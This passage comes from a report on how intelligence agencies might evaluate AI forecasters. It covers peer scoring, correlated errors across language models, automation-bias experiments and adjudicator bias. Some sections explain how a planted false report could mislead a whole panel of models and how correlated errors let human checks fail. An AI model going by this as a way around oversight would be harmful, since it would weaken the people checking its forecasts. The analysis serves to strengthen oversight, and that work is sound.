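2. A random draw ends the market with a small probability. Otherwise the next forecaster arrives, sees all the earlier forecasts, and states another probability.
3. When the market ends, the last forecast becomes the reference, $r$, and takes the place of the outcome.
4. The last $k$ forecasters receive a flat fee. The organiser pays each earlier one for improving on the forecast before it, as judged by the reference.

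If a forecaster moves the market from $q_{t-1}$ to $q_t$, the payment is

$$r\,\ln\frac{q_t}{q_{t-1}} + (1-r)\,\ln\frac{1-q_t}{1-q_{t-1}}$$

This is the improvement in cross-entropy, a forecast's expected log score if the event's true probability were $r$. A forecaster who moves the market from 30% to 50% scores 0.26 if the last forecast is 70%, and −0.08 if it is 30%.

The last forecaster makes a sensible reference because they have seen everyone else's forecasts and also know something new. The flat fee is meant to prevent manipulation. Forecasters earn more for agreeing with the reference near 0% or 100% than near 50%, so someone whose reference came next in line could profit by exaggerating their forecast and moving the reference's forecast in the same direction. If their forecast were hidden from the reference, they would instead shift it towards what everybody already knew. If $k$ more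 people add private information in between, the exaggeration has little effect on the last forecast.

The number of later forecasters needed can be large. Suppose each has one private clue that points the right way 80% of the time. By Srinivasan and colleagues' formula, 21 later forecasters are enough to guarantee that a forecaster will expect the final figure to be within one percentage point of their true belief, whatever they report. If the clues are right only 70% of the time, the same guarantee requires 45. Fewer might be enough in practice, but few agencies have even 21 cleared people with separate information about the same secret.

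The proof has five assumptions. Forecasters are rational, indifferent to risk and start with the same view of the probabilities, and everyone knows this. Different clues lead to different probabilities, so later forecasters can work out what earlier ones knew. Every clue is informative to at least some minimum degree, and none is decisive. The clues are also independent given the outcome, so once the outcome is known, one forecaster's clue doesn't help predict another's. This last assumption fails when two analysts read the same intercept.

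Even when all five conditions hold, honesty is only an equilibrium, meaning it is a forecaster's best strategy if the others are honest too. Everyone could instead repeat the starting figure, though they would then earn nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues left experiments to future work.

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a successor design meant to make the reference less circular. Traders submit evidence as well as probabilities. Once a set number of pieces of evidence has arrived, the market picks a winning answer at random, with better odds for answers that more of the evidence supports. Outsiders can at least inspect the evidence, but a forged document would count too, and the design relies on a language model to check submissions unless somebody disputes them.

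### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring is simpler, and people have tried it. The organiser recruits forecasters with good records, divides them into two separate groups, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to try hard to forecast accurately, each person's best strategy is to do the same.

Karger and colleagues tested scoring against other forecasters in a randomised experiment in June 2021. They asked 1,479 people online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, and kept 1,284 after applying exclusions set in advance. They told one group that $100 prizes would go to the five people whose forecasts were closest to the outcomes. In the reciprocal group, the prizes were for the people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. A control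 group was offered a lottery unrelated to accuracy. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations, with the control group's mean set at zero. Lower figures are better.

| Group | People | Error of the best guess | Error across five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
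| Not scored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People scored against superforecasters were as accurate as people scored on outcomes in their best guesses, the main measure (p = 0.40), but slightly less accurate on the full set of percentiles (p = 0.03). Both groups clearly beat the control group.

This is good evidence that people take as much care when promised a peer score as when promised a score based on outcomes. It is weaker evidence that the peer score is a good measure, because the researchers judged accuracy by the outcomes. The reference panel was also unusually strong, which the participants knew.

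The other study used questions whose correct answers could never be known. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks predicting American COVID-19 deaths with and without each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams had no contact with each other, but their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 were very similar (a rank correlation of 0.83).

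The teams also expected far too few deaths. Their combined median forecast was 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The United States reported just under 379,000 in 2020 and just under 317,000 more by late September 2021. Their ranking of policies could still be right, and later research supports parts of it, such as the small benefit from banning gatherings of more than 50 people. But several later studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy. The results of the two careful teams were highly correlated even though both had made a large error.

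Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards admitted that they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their exact beliefs. The differences averaged about 15%.

Private information is a harder problem for an agency. Karger and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who finds a useful article in an uncommon language but will ignore it if the other team is unlikely to see it. They propose large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But intelligence agencies restrict reports from their best sources to a handful of people.

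### Does agreement predict accuracy?

To rate a finished AI forecaster, an agency needs to know whether forecasters with good peer scores turn out to be accurate. Atanasov and Himmelstein tested this on 515 people from the Good Judgment Project who had worked alone, randomly splitting each person's questions into two halves. Distance from the crowd's forecast on one half had a correlation of 0.60 with error on the other half. Past accuracy was a better predictor, at 0.74, but it can't be measured until outcomes are known. Tests of reasoning ability were weaker predictors, at 0.27.

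Other data give weaker results. Among 175 people who forecast 11 events, the average correlation was 0.44. Atanasov and Himmelstein also cite a study that compared forecasters in pairs after 30 questions. The forecaster in each pair with the better peer score was more accurate on new questions about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the group of 175, peer scores were slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than the best ones, so they may help least in choosing between two strong AI systems.

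These correlations depend on the crowd being mostly right. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe 20 equally skilled forecasters, 19 of whom rely on the same information and give the same answer. The twentieth has different information and disagrees. A peer score would rank that person last, even though the crowd might lose more by dropping them than by dropping any of the others.

There is some evidence that peer scoring can rank language models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applied a related method to three sizes of Meta's Llama model across 85 subject areas, using a small model from another company to help with the scoring. The larger models scored higher. But the largest Llama was about fifty times the size of the smallest, and an agency would be choosing between systems much closer in quality.

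### Three models and one planted report

Suppose an adversary plants a report that its army is about to attack a neighbour. The true chance of an attack is 20%. The report misleads three AI forecasters, and each gives a forecast of 80%. Their forecasts agree exactly, so each gets a perfect peer score of 0. Their expected Brier score is 0.52, about twice the 0.25 they would get by always answering 50%, and lower scores are better.

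A fourth model gives the report little weight and answers 20%. Its expected Brier score is 0.16, the best possible, but its squared distance from the other three models' answers is 0.36, so it has the worst peer score on the panel.

The more elaborate methods fail in the same way. In a self-resolving market that starts at 20%, the first model misled by the lie moves the price to 80%, the rest confirm it, and the first model gains 0.83. A model that moved the price back to 20% would lose 0.83 once the others had restored it to 80%. A surrogate scoring rule that estimates error rates from agreement would assign a near-zero error rate to models that always agree.

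The score can mislead even when the models agree only partly. If two models' forecasts are typically 20 percentage points from the truth and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the forecasts will typically differ by about 13 points. Two independent forecasters with typical errors of 9 points would differ by as much, so the panel can look more than twice as accurate as it is.

### How alike are language models' errors?

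The broadest measurements of shared errors come from multiple-choice tests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

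Kim and colleagues also used one model, instead of the answer key, to mark the other models' answers. This model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it shared many of their mistakes, and underrated more accurate ones. An agency that used a trusted older model as its reference could therefore fail to notice that a new one was better.

More recent work supports this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a small exploratory study, GPT-4.1 and Claude models that shared a wrong answer to a hard science question each tended to repeat it, so rerunning them would not expose the error.

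*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three behave like a single forecaster with some noise.

That figure overstates the problem. Spiro measured each error as the gap between the forecast and the outcome. When an event with a 30% chance happens, every sensible forecaster misses in the same direction, so some correlation is unavoidable. The amount can be roughly estimated from Brier scores on the same questions, which were 0.084 for the human crowd and 0.16 to 0.18 for the models. If the crowd's forecasts were the true probabilities and each model strayed from them independently, the models' errors would still have a correlation of about 0.5. The measured 0.77 is well above that, so the models probably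 share mistakes, but much of the figure comes from the way it was calculated. The models were also older and had no web search.

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 113 Metaculus questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave very similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and an open-weight model specially trained in forecasting differed more. On a scale where perfect foresight earns 100, the best combination of five forecasts scored about 1.7 points lower without Grok 4, but less than 0.1 lower without GPT-5 or Gemini. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own. The sample is small and the differences have no confidence intervals, but they show a clear risk in peer scoring, because Grok 4 would have scored worse against a panel of the three similar models for the same differences that made it useful in combination.

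Models do not all make the same errors, however. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, compared 70 AI forecasters in 16 groups on ForecastBench. In 11 groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest single model when the researchers used past outcomes to weight the two models. With about 70 pairs per group, luck may explain some of these results. Adding more models did not reliably improve the forecasts.

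### What an independent panel would need

A panel's size does not make up for a lack of independence among its forecasters. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined 28 models that research teams had built to forecast COVID-19 cases. Combining them cut the error by 34%, but would have cut it by 97% if the models had been unbiased and their errors independent.

An agency should start with models from different families, but coming from different companies is weak evidence that models make different errors. The agency could run the candidates on a few hundred resolved questions and compare how each model's forecasts differ from a good human forecast, which avoids the flaw in Spiro's measure. A secure network may have only one or two models available. Five copies of one model with different prompts would make a poor panel, since Aitchison and colleagues found that repeated forecasts from the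 same model add little.

Giving each model different sources would protect better against a planted report. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites evidence that AI agents are less prone to herding when each receives different material, and recommends that evaluators report how much the evidence overlaps. An agency would have to divide its files by original source, because reports from three stations may all repeat one informant. If only one of the three models had seen the planted report, the forecasts would have been 80%, 20% and 20%, and somebody would have asked why they differed.

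The forecasts would look the same if the report were genuine and the attack were coming. The model that had the secret report would then get the worst score even though it was right. When forecasters have different files, the agency should examine the source behind a disagreement and leave the disagreement out of the scores.

Splitting the files also conflicts with the design of self-resolving markets, where the reference should know more than the forecaster being scored. An agency could avoid this by using two rounds. The models would first forecast from separate files. A reference panel made up of others would then read all the files and the reasons for any disagreement, and set the figure used for scoring. If the lie also fooled that panel, the scores would still be wrong.

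The reference panel should include people, chosen for their records on questions that have resolved. They need to answer before they see the model's forecast, since it may influence theirs. Even then, they may share some of the model's errors. Across five topics, Spiro found a correlation of 0.87 between the human crowd's biases before ChatGPT's launch and the models' later biases, perhaps because the models learned from human writing. Five topics are too few to be sure of the correlation (p = 0.053). Spiro found no clear sign that the models had since influenced the crowd, but the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one estimated.

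An agency can use old cases of deception to test whether a reference panel's errors are independent of the AI forecaster's. Suppose false reports misled each of them in 12 of 40 such cases. If their errors were independent, both would be misled in about four cases. If both were misled in ten, the panel would be a poor check on the forecaster where deception is likely. This would be true even if some of those ten lies could have fooled almost anyone, because an adversary would choose lies of that kind.

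## How analysts and officers respond to AI advice

An AI forecast can influence the officials who read it as easily as it can influence a reference panel, and agencies count on those officials to catch the machine's mistakes. They can fail through a tendency to follow a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias) or less than it warrants (algorithm aversion).

Trusting automated systems too much and rejecting their correct output may both have led to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Faults in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification contributed, as did an organisational habit of defaulting to the automatic settings. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin,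 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's, judging by features such as its wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds for each aircraft and some features partly or wholly hidden.

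In most of the real rounds, a supposed teammate then offered an identification, and participants could change their answer. The instructions described the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of how the teammate was described.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with their background in AI, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience. Other things being equal, the rate was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that much more knowledge makes them more discerning.

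These rates don't show how often the advice misled people, because they include changes from wrong answers to right ones. The 16% is also uncertain, because few participants knew much about AI. Only 25 of about 9,000 correctly answered both quiz questions about AI.

Most participants could also barely do the task. The average score in the practice rounds was 2.65 out of five, and guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to a well-tested machine's, so accepting its advice is not necessarily bias.

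### The West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The researchers measured automation bias by counting how often participants switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice. They used only the easier rounds, in which participants could have checked the advice against the picture. Cadets made this error in 3.9% of 516 rounds and the public in 9.0% of 1,592. Those totals include rounds in which the AI was right, so the error was impossible. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%), after adjustment for differences such as sex and practice scores.

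Military training may explain the gap, but other explanations are possible. The public took the test in 2022, when far fewer people had used a language model. The cadets also got 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. The adjustment should account for some of this difference, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of ability. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

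Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion, which they define as failing to follow correct advice, in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the public's. They conclude that it was far more common than automation bias, but this is probably a result of how they counted, because the count seems to include cadets who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. If the AI was right in half of the cadets' 516 rounds, it gave correct advice about 258 times, and the 229 reported cases of aversion would be 89% of those. But cadets who were right 77% of the time during practice would have disagreed with correct advice only about 59 times.

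On the same rough assumptions, the cadets accepted about half of the correct advice that contradicted them and a tenth of the wrong advice. If so, they judged the advice fairly well and did not generally refuse to listen to machines.

Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer if the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues interpret the response to the testing description as a sign of well-placed trust. It might be in real life, but in the experiment the "tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others. Officials might react the same way to an AI forecaster labelled as having matched superforecasters, even if it had been tested only on public questions.

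### The replica targeting aid

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a close replica of a real AI system that recommends targets, then asked participants to decide on strikes.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI. The gap was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, despite the common fear that officers will approve whatever a machine proposes. Shereshevsky cautions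 that this is a single study with clear limitations.

One limitation of the study is that strike decisions have no known correct answer. Participants trusted the AI less than they trusted human officers, but they may still have trusted both too much. Suppose that only 40% of the proposed strikes were justified, and participants approved 70% of the strikes proposed by humans and 60% of those proposed by the AI. They would show aversion to the AI relative to humans, but also automation bias, because they approved more of the AI's proposals than were justified.

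A reader commenting on *AI for Military Support* (2026), a Schneier on Security blog post about the study, wondered whether the personnel had behaved differently because researchers were watching. The reader pointed to reports that Israeli operators in Gaza had approved suggestions from Lavender, an AI system for identifying suspected militants, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such hasty decisions were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, testing individual officers would not reveal the problem, because even a sceptical officer can be working under rules that require deference to the system.

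### Experiments with intelligence staff

The most relevant study of intelligence staff is *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), a National Intelligence University monograph. In one experiment, experienced professionals counted four-door cars in blurry satellite images. In a second, business analysts and editors from the intelligence community counted errors in written passages. Each time, a supposed "AI agent" suggested an answer, but the suggestions were random numbers centred on the right answer.

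Some participants saw only the AI's suggestion, while others also saw the output of six supposed models, with statistics for working out which was best. People who got this fuller explanation were more accurate and said they had relied more on the AI, but their answers were no closer to its suggestions. Participants who could choose how much explanation to see were also more accurate, whichever version they chose, and disliked the AI less. The suggestions were random, so the improvement probably came from people paying closer attention to the task.

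In a separate experiment with 103 members of the public, Hood varied how the AI expressed its advice. Some people practised with phrases such as "likely" and then received figures such as "75-percent probability", or the reverse. Participants whom Hood had led to feel inexpert accepted more of the advice when the format changed. The same could happen at an agency that trains staff on numerical forecasts and then delivers forecasts in words.

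Hood's professionals misjudged how much they relied on the machine, which is a reason for caution about surveys of trust. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey that gave officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges descriptions of AI systems with different features. The officers trusted AI more when it was precise, had a non-lethal purpose and operated under some human control and international oversight. The survey is useful evidence of what senior officers want from AI, but weaker evidence of what they would do with a forecast in practice.

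### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | Could they check the advice? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | Sometimes, from the picture | Most reliance on AI among people with a modest background in it |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 members of the public | Yes, in the rounds counted | Cadets followed wrong advice about half as often |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Only against the information supplied | AI trusted less than human officers |
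| Hood | Experienced professionals | Yes, by counting again | Explanations improved accuracy but not reliance |

Some of the disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things. Kahn and colleagues measured how often people made errors by following a machine's advice, while the Israeli study measured whether people preferred a human source. The same officer could prefer a human source and still follow a machine's wrong advice.

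The stakes also differed. Misidentifying an aircraft in a survey harms nobody, but the Israeli participants were deciding whether to approve strikes that could kill civilians, and their aversion grew with the expected damage. Officials might similarly doubt a forecast that would justify drastic action and accept one that would require none. If an AI forecaster puts the chance of an attack at 2%, a busy official can move on to other work. The aircraft experiments could not measure errors in which people fail to act because the AI gave no warning.

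More detailed explanations closed the gap in the Israeli study, but that does not show that participants approved the right strikes. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding. Language models make this harder to manage because they can write a fluent justification for a bad forecast as easily as for a good one.

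A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. A better AI forecaster could therefore make its users less likely to catch its remaining mistakes.

### Forecasting with a language-model assistant

Identifying aircraft is very different from estimating the chance of a coup. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) studied a closer task, in which 991 people answered six forecasting questions and could consult a language model as they worked. One group's assistant had instructions to follow the methods of superforecasters. Another group's was designed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates. A control group had a less advanced model that gave no numerical forecasts.

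The two stronger assistants, one good and one faulty, both made people's forecasts between 24% and 28% more accurate than the control group's, a surprisingly large gain for the faulty one. One question had an outsized effect on the results. Without it, the gains were 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the faulty one. If those figures are reductions in error, people with the faulty assistant had errors about 20% larger than people with the good one.

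The researchers dropped that question after seeing the data, so the evidence for a difference between the assistants is tentative. The result also doesn't show that people noticed the faults and corrected for them. An overconfident model's forecasts can still be informative, so people might have gained simply by copying them. With only six questions each, participants had little chance to learn how reliable their assistant was.

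*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports that models amplify people's overconfidence. Its 1,364 participants first answered questions and stated their confidence without help. Those in the main analysis were right 62% of the time and 66% confident on average, so they were only slightly overconfident at that stage. An analyst who consults a model may likewise become surer of a judgement without making it more accurate.

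People may also make a good model's forecasts worse. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked 346 experienced managers, three MBA-trained investors and several language models to predict which live projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would do best. The people's rankings correlated with the outcomes at between 0.04 and 0.45, compared with 0.74 for the best model. Teams that combined people and AI did no better than the best model alone.

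If the same were true of intelligence questions, an agency that let analysts adjust every forecast could expect to lose accuracy. But a human check is mostly meant for exceptional cases, such as a report that an analyst knows to be planted, and a contest about Kickstarter projects is a poor test of how well people handle such cases.

### Learning whom to trust without feedback

In most of these experiments the researchers knew the right answer, and in the aircraft test participants practised with immediate feedback. Users of secret forecasts seldom get such feedback, and they would learn little from a single outcome.

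To tell whether the events that an AI forecaster puts at 80% happen 80% of the time or only 60%, an analyst needs about 29 outcomes, by the approximation used earlier for coups. If the system makes ten such forecasts a year on the analyst's subject, and the analyst learns what happened in a third of the cases, collecting 29 outcomes will take almost nine years.

Without feedback, users have to judge the system by things such as its reputation, its prose, or whether its answer matches their own. The last is especially risky, because an analyst who trusts the system only when it agrees with them will ignore it whenever it offers something new.

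### When agreement means little

An analyst's approval is imperfect evidence that a forecast is good, though agencies may be tempted to rely on it. Suppose half of an AI forecaster's judgements are sound, and an analyst working alone would agree with 80% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones. A judgement the analyst agrees with then has a 73% chance of being sound, up from 50%.

If the analyst sees the machine's judgement first and defers to it half the time, the analyst will agree with 90% of the sound judgements and 65% of the unsound ones, so agreement raises the chance that the judgement is sound only to 58%. If five analysts agree, the odds that the judgement is sound are about 135 to 1 when each reaches a view independently, but only about 5 to 1 when each has seen the forecast and defers half the time.

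Spiro describes AI as a new kind of social influence, because many forecasters can privately consult the same authoritative source. Five analysts who never spoke to one another may all have asked the same model, so their forecasts may not be independent.

Some specialists in intelligence analysis argue that language models now influence analysts even before a forecast is made, by affecting how they frame a problem and which explanations they consider. They also argue that analysts give the output too much weight because it sounds authoritative, and they worry that junior analysts will learn less from their mentors. This is expert opinion, and the experiments above did not test it, since their participants received a question that somebody else had already framed.

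### Adjudicators who have seen the forecast

The adjudicator who decides whether an event happened can be influenced in the same way. There is little risk of this with a coup or an invasion, but many outcomes are ambiguous, including about a fifth of those in the Canadian record.

A hypothetical AI forecaster gives an 80% chance to each of 100 events, of which 60 happen, and a 20% chance to each of another 100, of which 40 happen. In each group, 20 events have ambiguous outcomes, but they happened at the same rate as the other events in that group. An adjudicator who has seen the forecasts resolves the ambiguous cases in the system's favour, recording all 20 in the first group as having happened and all 20 in the second as not having happened.

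| Adjudication | 80% forecasts recorded as happening | 20% forecasts recorded as happening | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.28 |
| Ambiguous cases follow the forecast | 68 of 100 | 32 of 100 | 0.23 |

The true score is worse than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%, but the recorded score is better than 0.25. The biased rulings improve both the system's apparent calibration and its apparent discrimination, so neither measure would reveal the problem. They would also favour a system whose forecasts the adjudicator had seen over one whose forecasts the adjudicator had not.

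Real adjudicators would probably lean toward the forecast less than this, and some might lean against it because they dislike the machine. No experiment seems to have measured the effect for AI forecasts of security events. An agency could measure it cheaply by giving adjudicators old ambiguous cases, each with an invented forecast of either 80% or 20%, chosen at random. If they ruled that the event had happened in 60% of the cases with the 80% forecast and 40% of those with the 20% forecast, about 76 cases in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

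The obvious remedy is to hide the forecast from adjudicators. This needs no experiment to justify it, because they cannot lean towards a number they don't know. But they may still learn it from a briefing or from a report that quotes it. The agency would need someone other than the adjudicators to remove the forecast from the files, and should ask the adjudicators afterwards to guess what it was. If they guess well on ambiguous cases, where the forecast is hard to infer from the evidence, it has probably leaked.

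### Recording a human estimate first

An agency can ask analysts to record their own probability before they see the machine's. This makes their agreement more informative and shows how far the machine moves them. If an analyst starts at 30%, sees an AI forecast of 70% and settles on 60%, the weight given to the machine is

$$w = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{AI} - \text{initial}} = \frac{60 - 30}{70 - 30} = 0.75$$

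Whether a weight of 0.75 on the machine's forecast is too high depends on how accurate the analyst and the machine are. If the analyst typically misses the true probability by 20 percentage points and the machine by 10, and their errors are independent and have no consistent direction, the best weight on the machine is 20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8. An agency can measure from the first day how much weight analysts give the machine, but it can't estimate the best weight until it knows how the forecast events turned out.

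The evidence that recording an estimate before seeing AI advice reduces automation bias is weaker than it appears. Participants in both aircraft experiments answered before seeing any advice, and the cadets were rarely misled. But no group saw the advice first, so it is unclear whether the order helped. Committing to an answer could also make people too reluctant to change it. An agency could find out by randomly varying the order on test questions.

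Separate estimates can also improve the final answer. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions analysts are right 75% of the time and the machine 85%, with independent errors. If the agency accepts answers on which the two agree and sends the rest to a second analyst who has seen neither answer, it will be right about 88% of the time and need the second analyst for about a third of the questions. If the first analyst sees the machine's answer and always copies it, the two never disagree and accuracy falls to 85%. The gain also shrinks if people and machines tend to make the same mistakes.

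*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) examines how to combine human and AI judgements, using data that include 1,055 forecasts by 111 people on 52 geopolitical questions and 21,302 human forecasts from ForecastBench. But it converts people's probabilities into yes-or-no answers, so a forecast of 55% counts the same as one of 95%. This is reasonable for studying decisions, but it doesn't show whether combining the judgements would improve calibration.

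### Planted test questions

An agency could test whether an analyst notices bad AI forecasts by mixing questions with known answers, such as old cases that few people remember, into the analyst's normal work. For some of these questions, the agency would replace the AI forecaster's real answer with a badly wrong one.

Hood's experiments, which compared people's actual reliance with their own accounts of it, show that something like this is feasible with intelligence staff.

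As a rough estimate based on the results for cadets and the public, an agency would need about 60 questions with deliberately wrong advice, or six for each of ten analysts, to distinguish a team that follows 8% of wrong advice from one that follows 18%. Measuring a single analyst that precisely would take far longer.

Planted questions could also supply some of the missing feedback if analysts learn the answers immediately afterwards. Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that people who sometimes see a system fail will watch it more closely. But nobody seems to have tested this with secret forecasts, and too many planted errors would lead analysts to distrust a good system. Planted errors should be about as common as the agency believes real errors are, even though this makes the test slower.

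Testing analysts with false forecasts also creates a safety risk, because an analyst who believes a false 80% forecast of an attack may warn somebody. The agency should tell staff that such tests occur, keep the false forecasts out of anything that leaves the agency, and reveal that each one was false as soon as the analyst has answered.

### Training

The cadets' results are the best evidence that training helps, but they can't show whether a West Point education made the difference, or which part of it did. The academy selects its students, and its courses cover decision-making and military technology as well as AI.

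Horowitz and Kahn's curve is a reason to be wary of short courses on AI. If people with a modest background in AI rely on it most, a short course could lead a sceptical analyst to rely on it more. This is speculative, because Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in background and did not train anyone. An agency could test its own course by assigning staff to it at random and giving everyone the same planted questions before and after.

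The course would have to teach staff to follow correct forecasts as well as reject wrong ones, since staff could avoid following any wrong forecast by rejecting them all. The agency should therefore count both "correct use" and "correct rejection", as Kahn and colleagues call them, but only in cases where the analyst's first answer differed from the machine's.

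## Official rules and who could do the checking

Agencies could use most of the methods described so far without new legal powers, but no public US rule appears to require agencies to measure an AI forecaster's calibration. Existing rules cover how analysts word probabilities and how agencies test some kinds of AI. In June 2026 the White House withdrew the most detailed rules on AI in national security, and by early December it did not seem to have published replacements.

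### Seven bands of probability

American intelligence analysts must follow ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies. When a report states how likely an event is, it must use one of these sets of terms:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
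| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale stops at 1%, so a one in a thousand chance that a standoff turns nuclear has no term of its own.

The directive separates confidence from likelihood. Confidence is how good a basis the analyst has for the judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources. Friedman, Baker and colleagues, in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, give the example of a fair coin: most people would say with high confidence that it has a 50% chance of landing heads. A report must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

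Analysts often confuse likelihood with confidence anyway. Friedman and colleagues point out that the 2017 US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election explained the official likelihood terms but used none of them in its key judgments. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Nobody can calculate a Brier score from these confidence levels. Nor could anyone calculate one for an AI forecaster like Murphy's, which gives both a probability and a confidence level, if the agency kept only the confidence level.

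Accuracy is one of the directive's nine standards of analytic craft. Analysts should make the most accurate judgments they can and not avoid difficult ones for fear of being wrong. The directive says that clear wording "permits assessment for accuracy when all necessary information is available", but it doesn't require anyone to compare forecasts with outcomes. It requires each agency to review its reports against the standards, which a reviewer can do without waiting for the outcomes.

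According to the U.S. Intelligence Community website, ODNI also evaluates hundreds of finished reports, surveys thousands of analysts and managers every year, interviews senior customers and reports the results to Congress. These checks can reveal bad reasoning and unhappy readers, but a well-argued report can still be wrong.

The directive covers all the community's analytic reports, presumably including any that a language model helps to write. It also requires reports to describe the quality and credibility of their methods. An agency that quoted an AI forecast could hardly do that well without knowing how the system's past forecasts had turned out. This is already a reason to track them, though the directive doesn't state it.

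### What a 3% forecast loses in words

Suppose an AI forecaster gives a 3% chance to each of 1,000 independent events, and the agency records only "almost no chance", which covers 1–5%. If 45 of the events happen, the 4.5% rate fits the recorded phrase but suggests that 3% was too low. If each event really had a 3% chance, about 30 would happen on average, and 45 or more would happen less than 1% of the time.

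Reporting probabilities in words can also hide whether a forecaster has any skill. Suppose one system gives a 1% probability to each of 500 events, of which 5 happen, and 5% to each of another 500, of which 25 happen. A second system gives 5% to each event in the first group and 1% to each in the second. If agencies report all these forecasts as "almost no chance", the two systems have identical records, with 30 events in 1,000 forecasts.

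To score a forecast given as a probability term, an evaluator has to convert the term back into a number, probably the midpoint of its band. A correct forecast of 1% then becomes 3%, which worsens its expected log score by about 16%. A forecast of 6% becomes "very unlikely" and then 12.5%, more than double.

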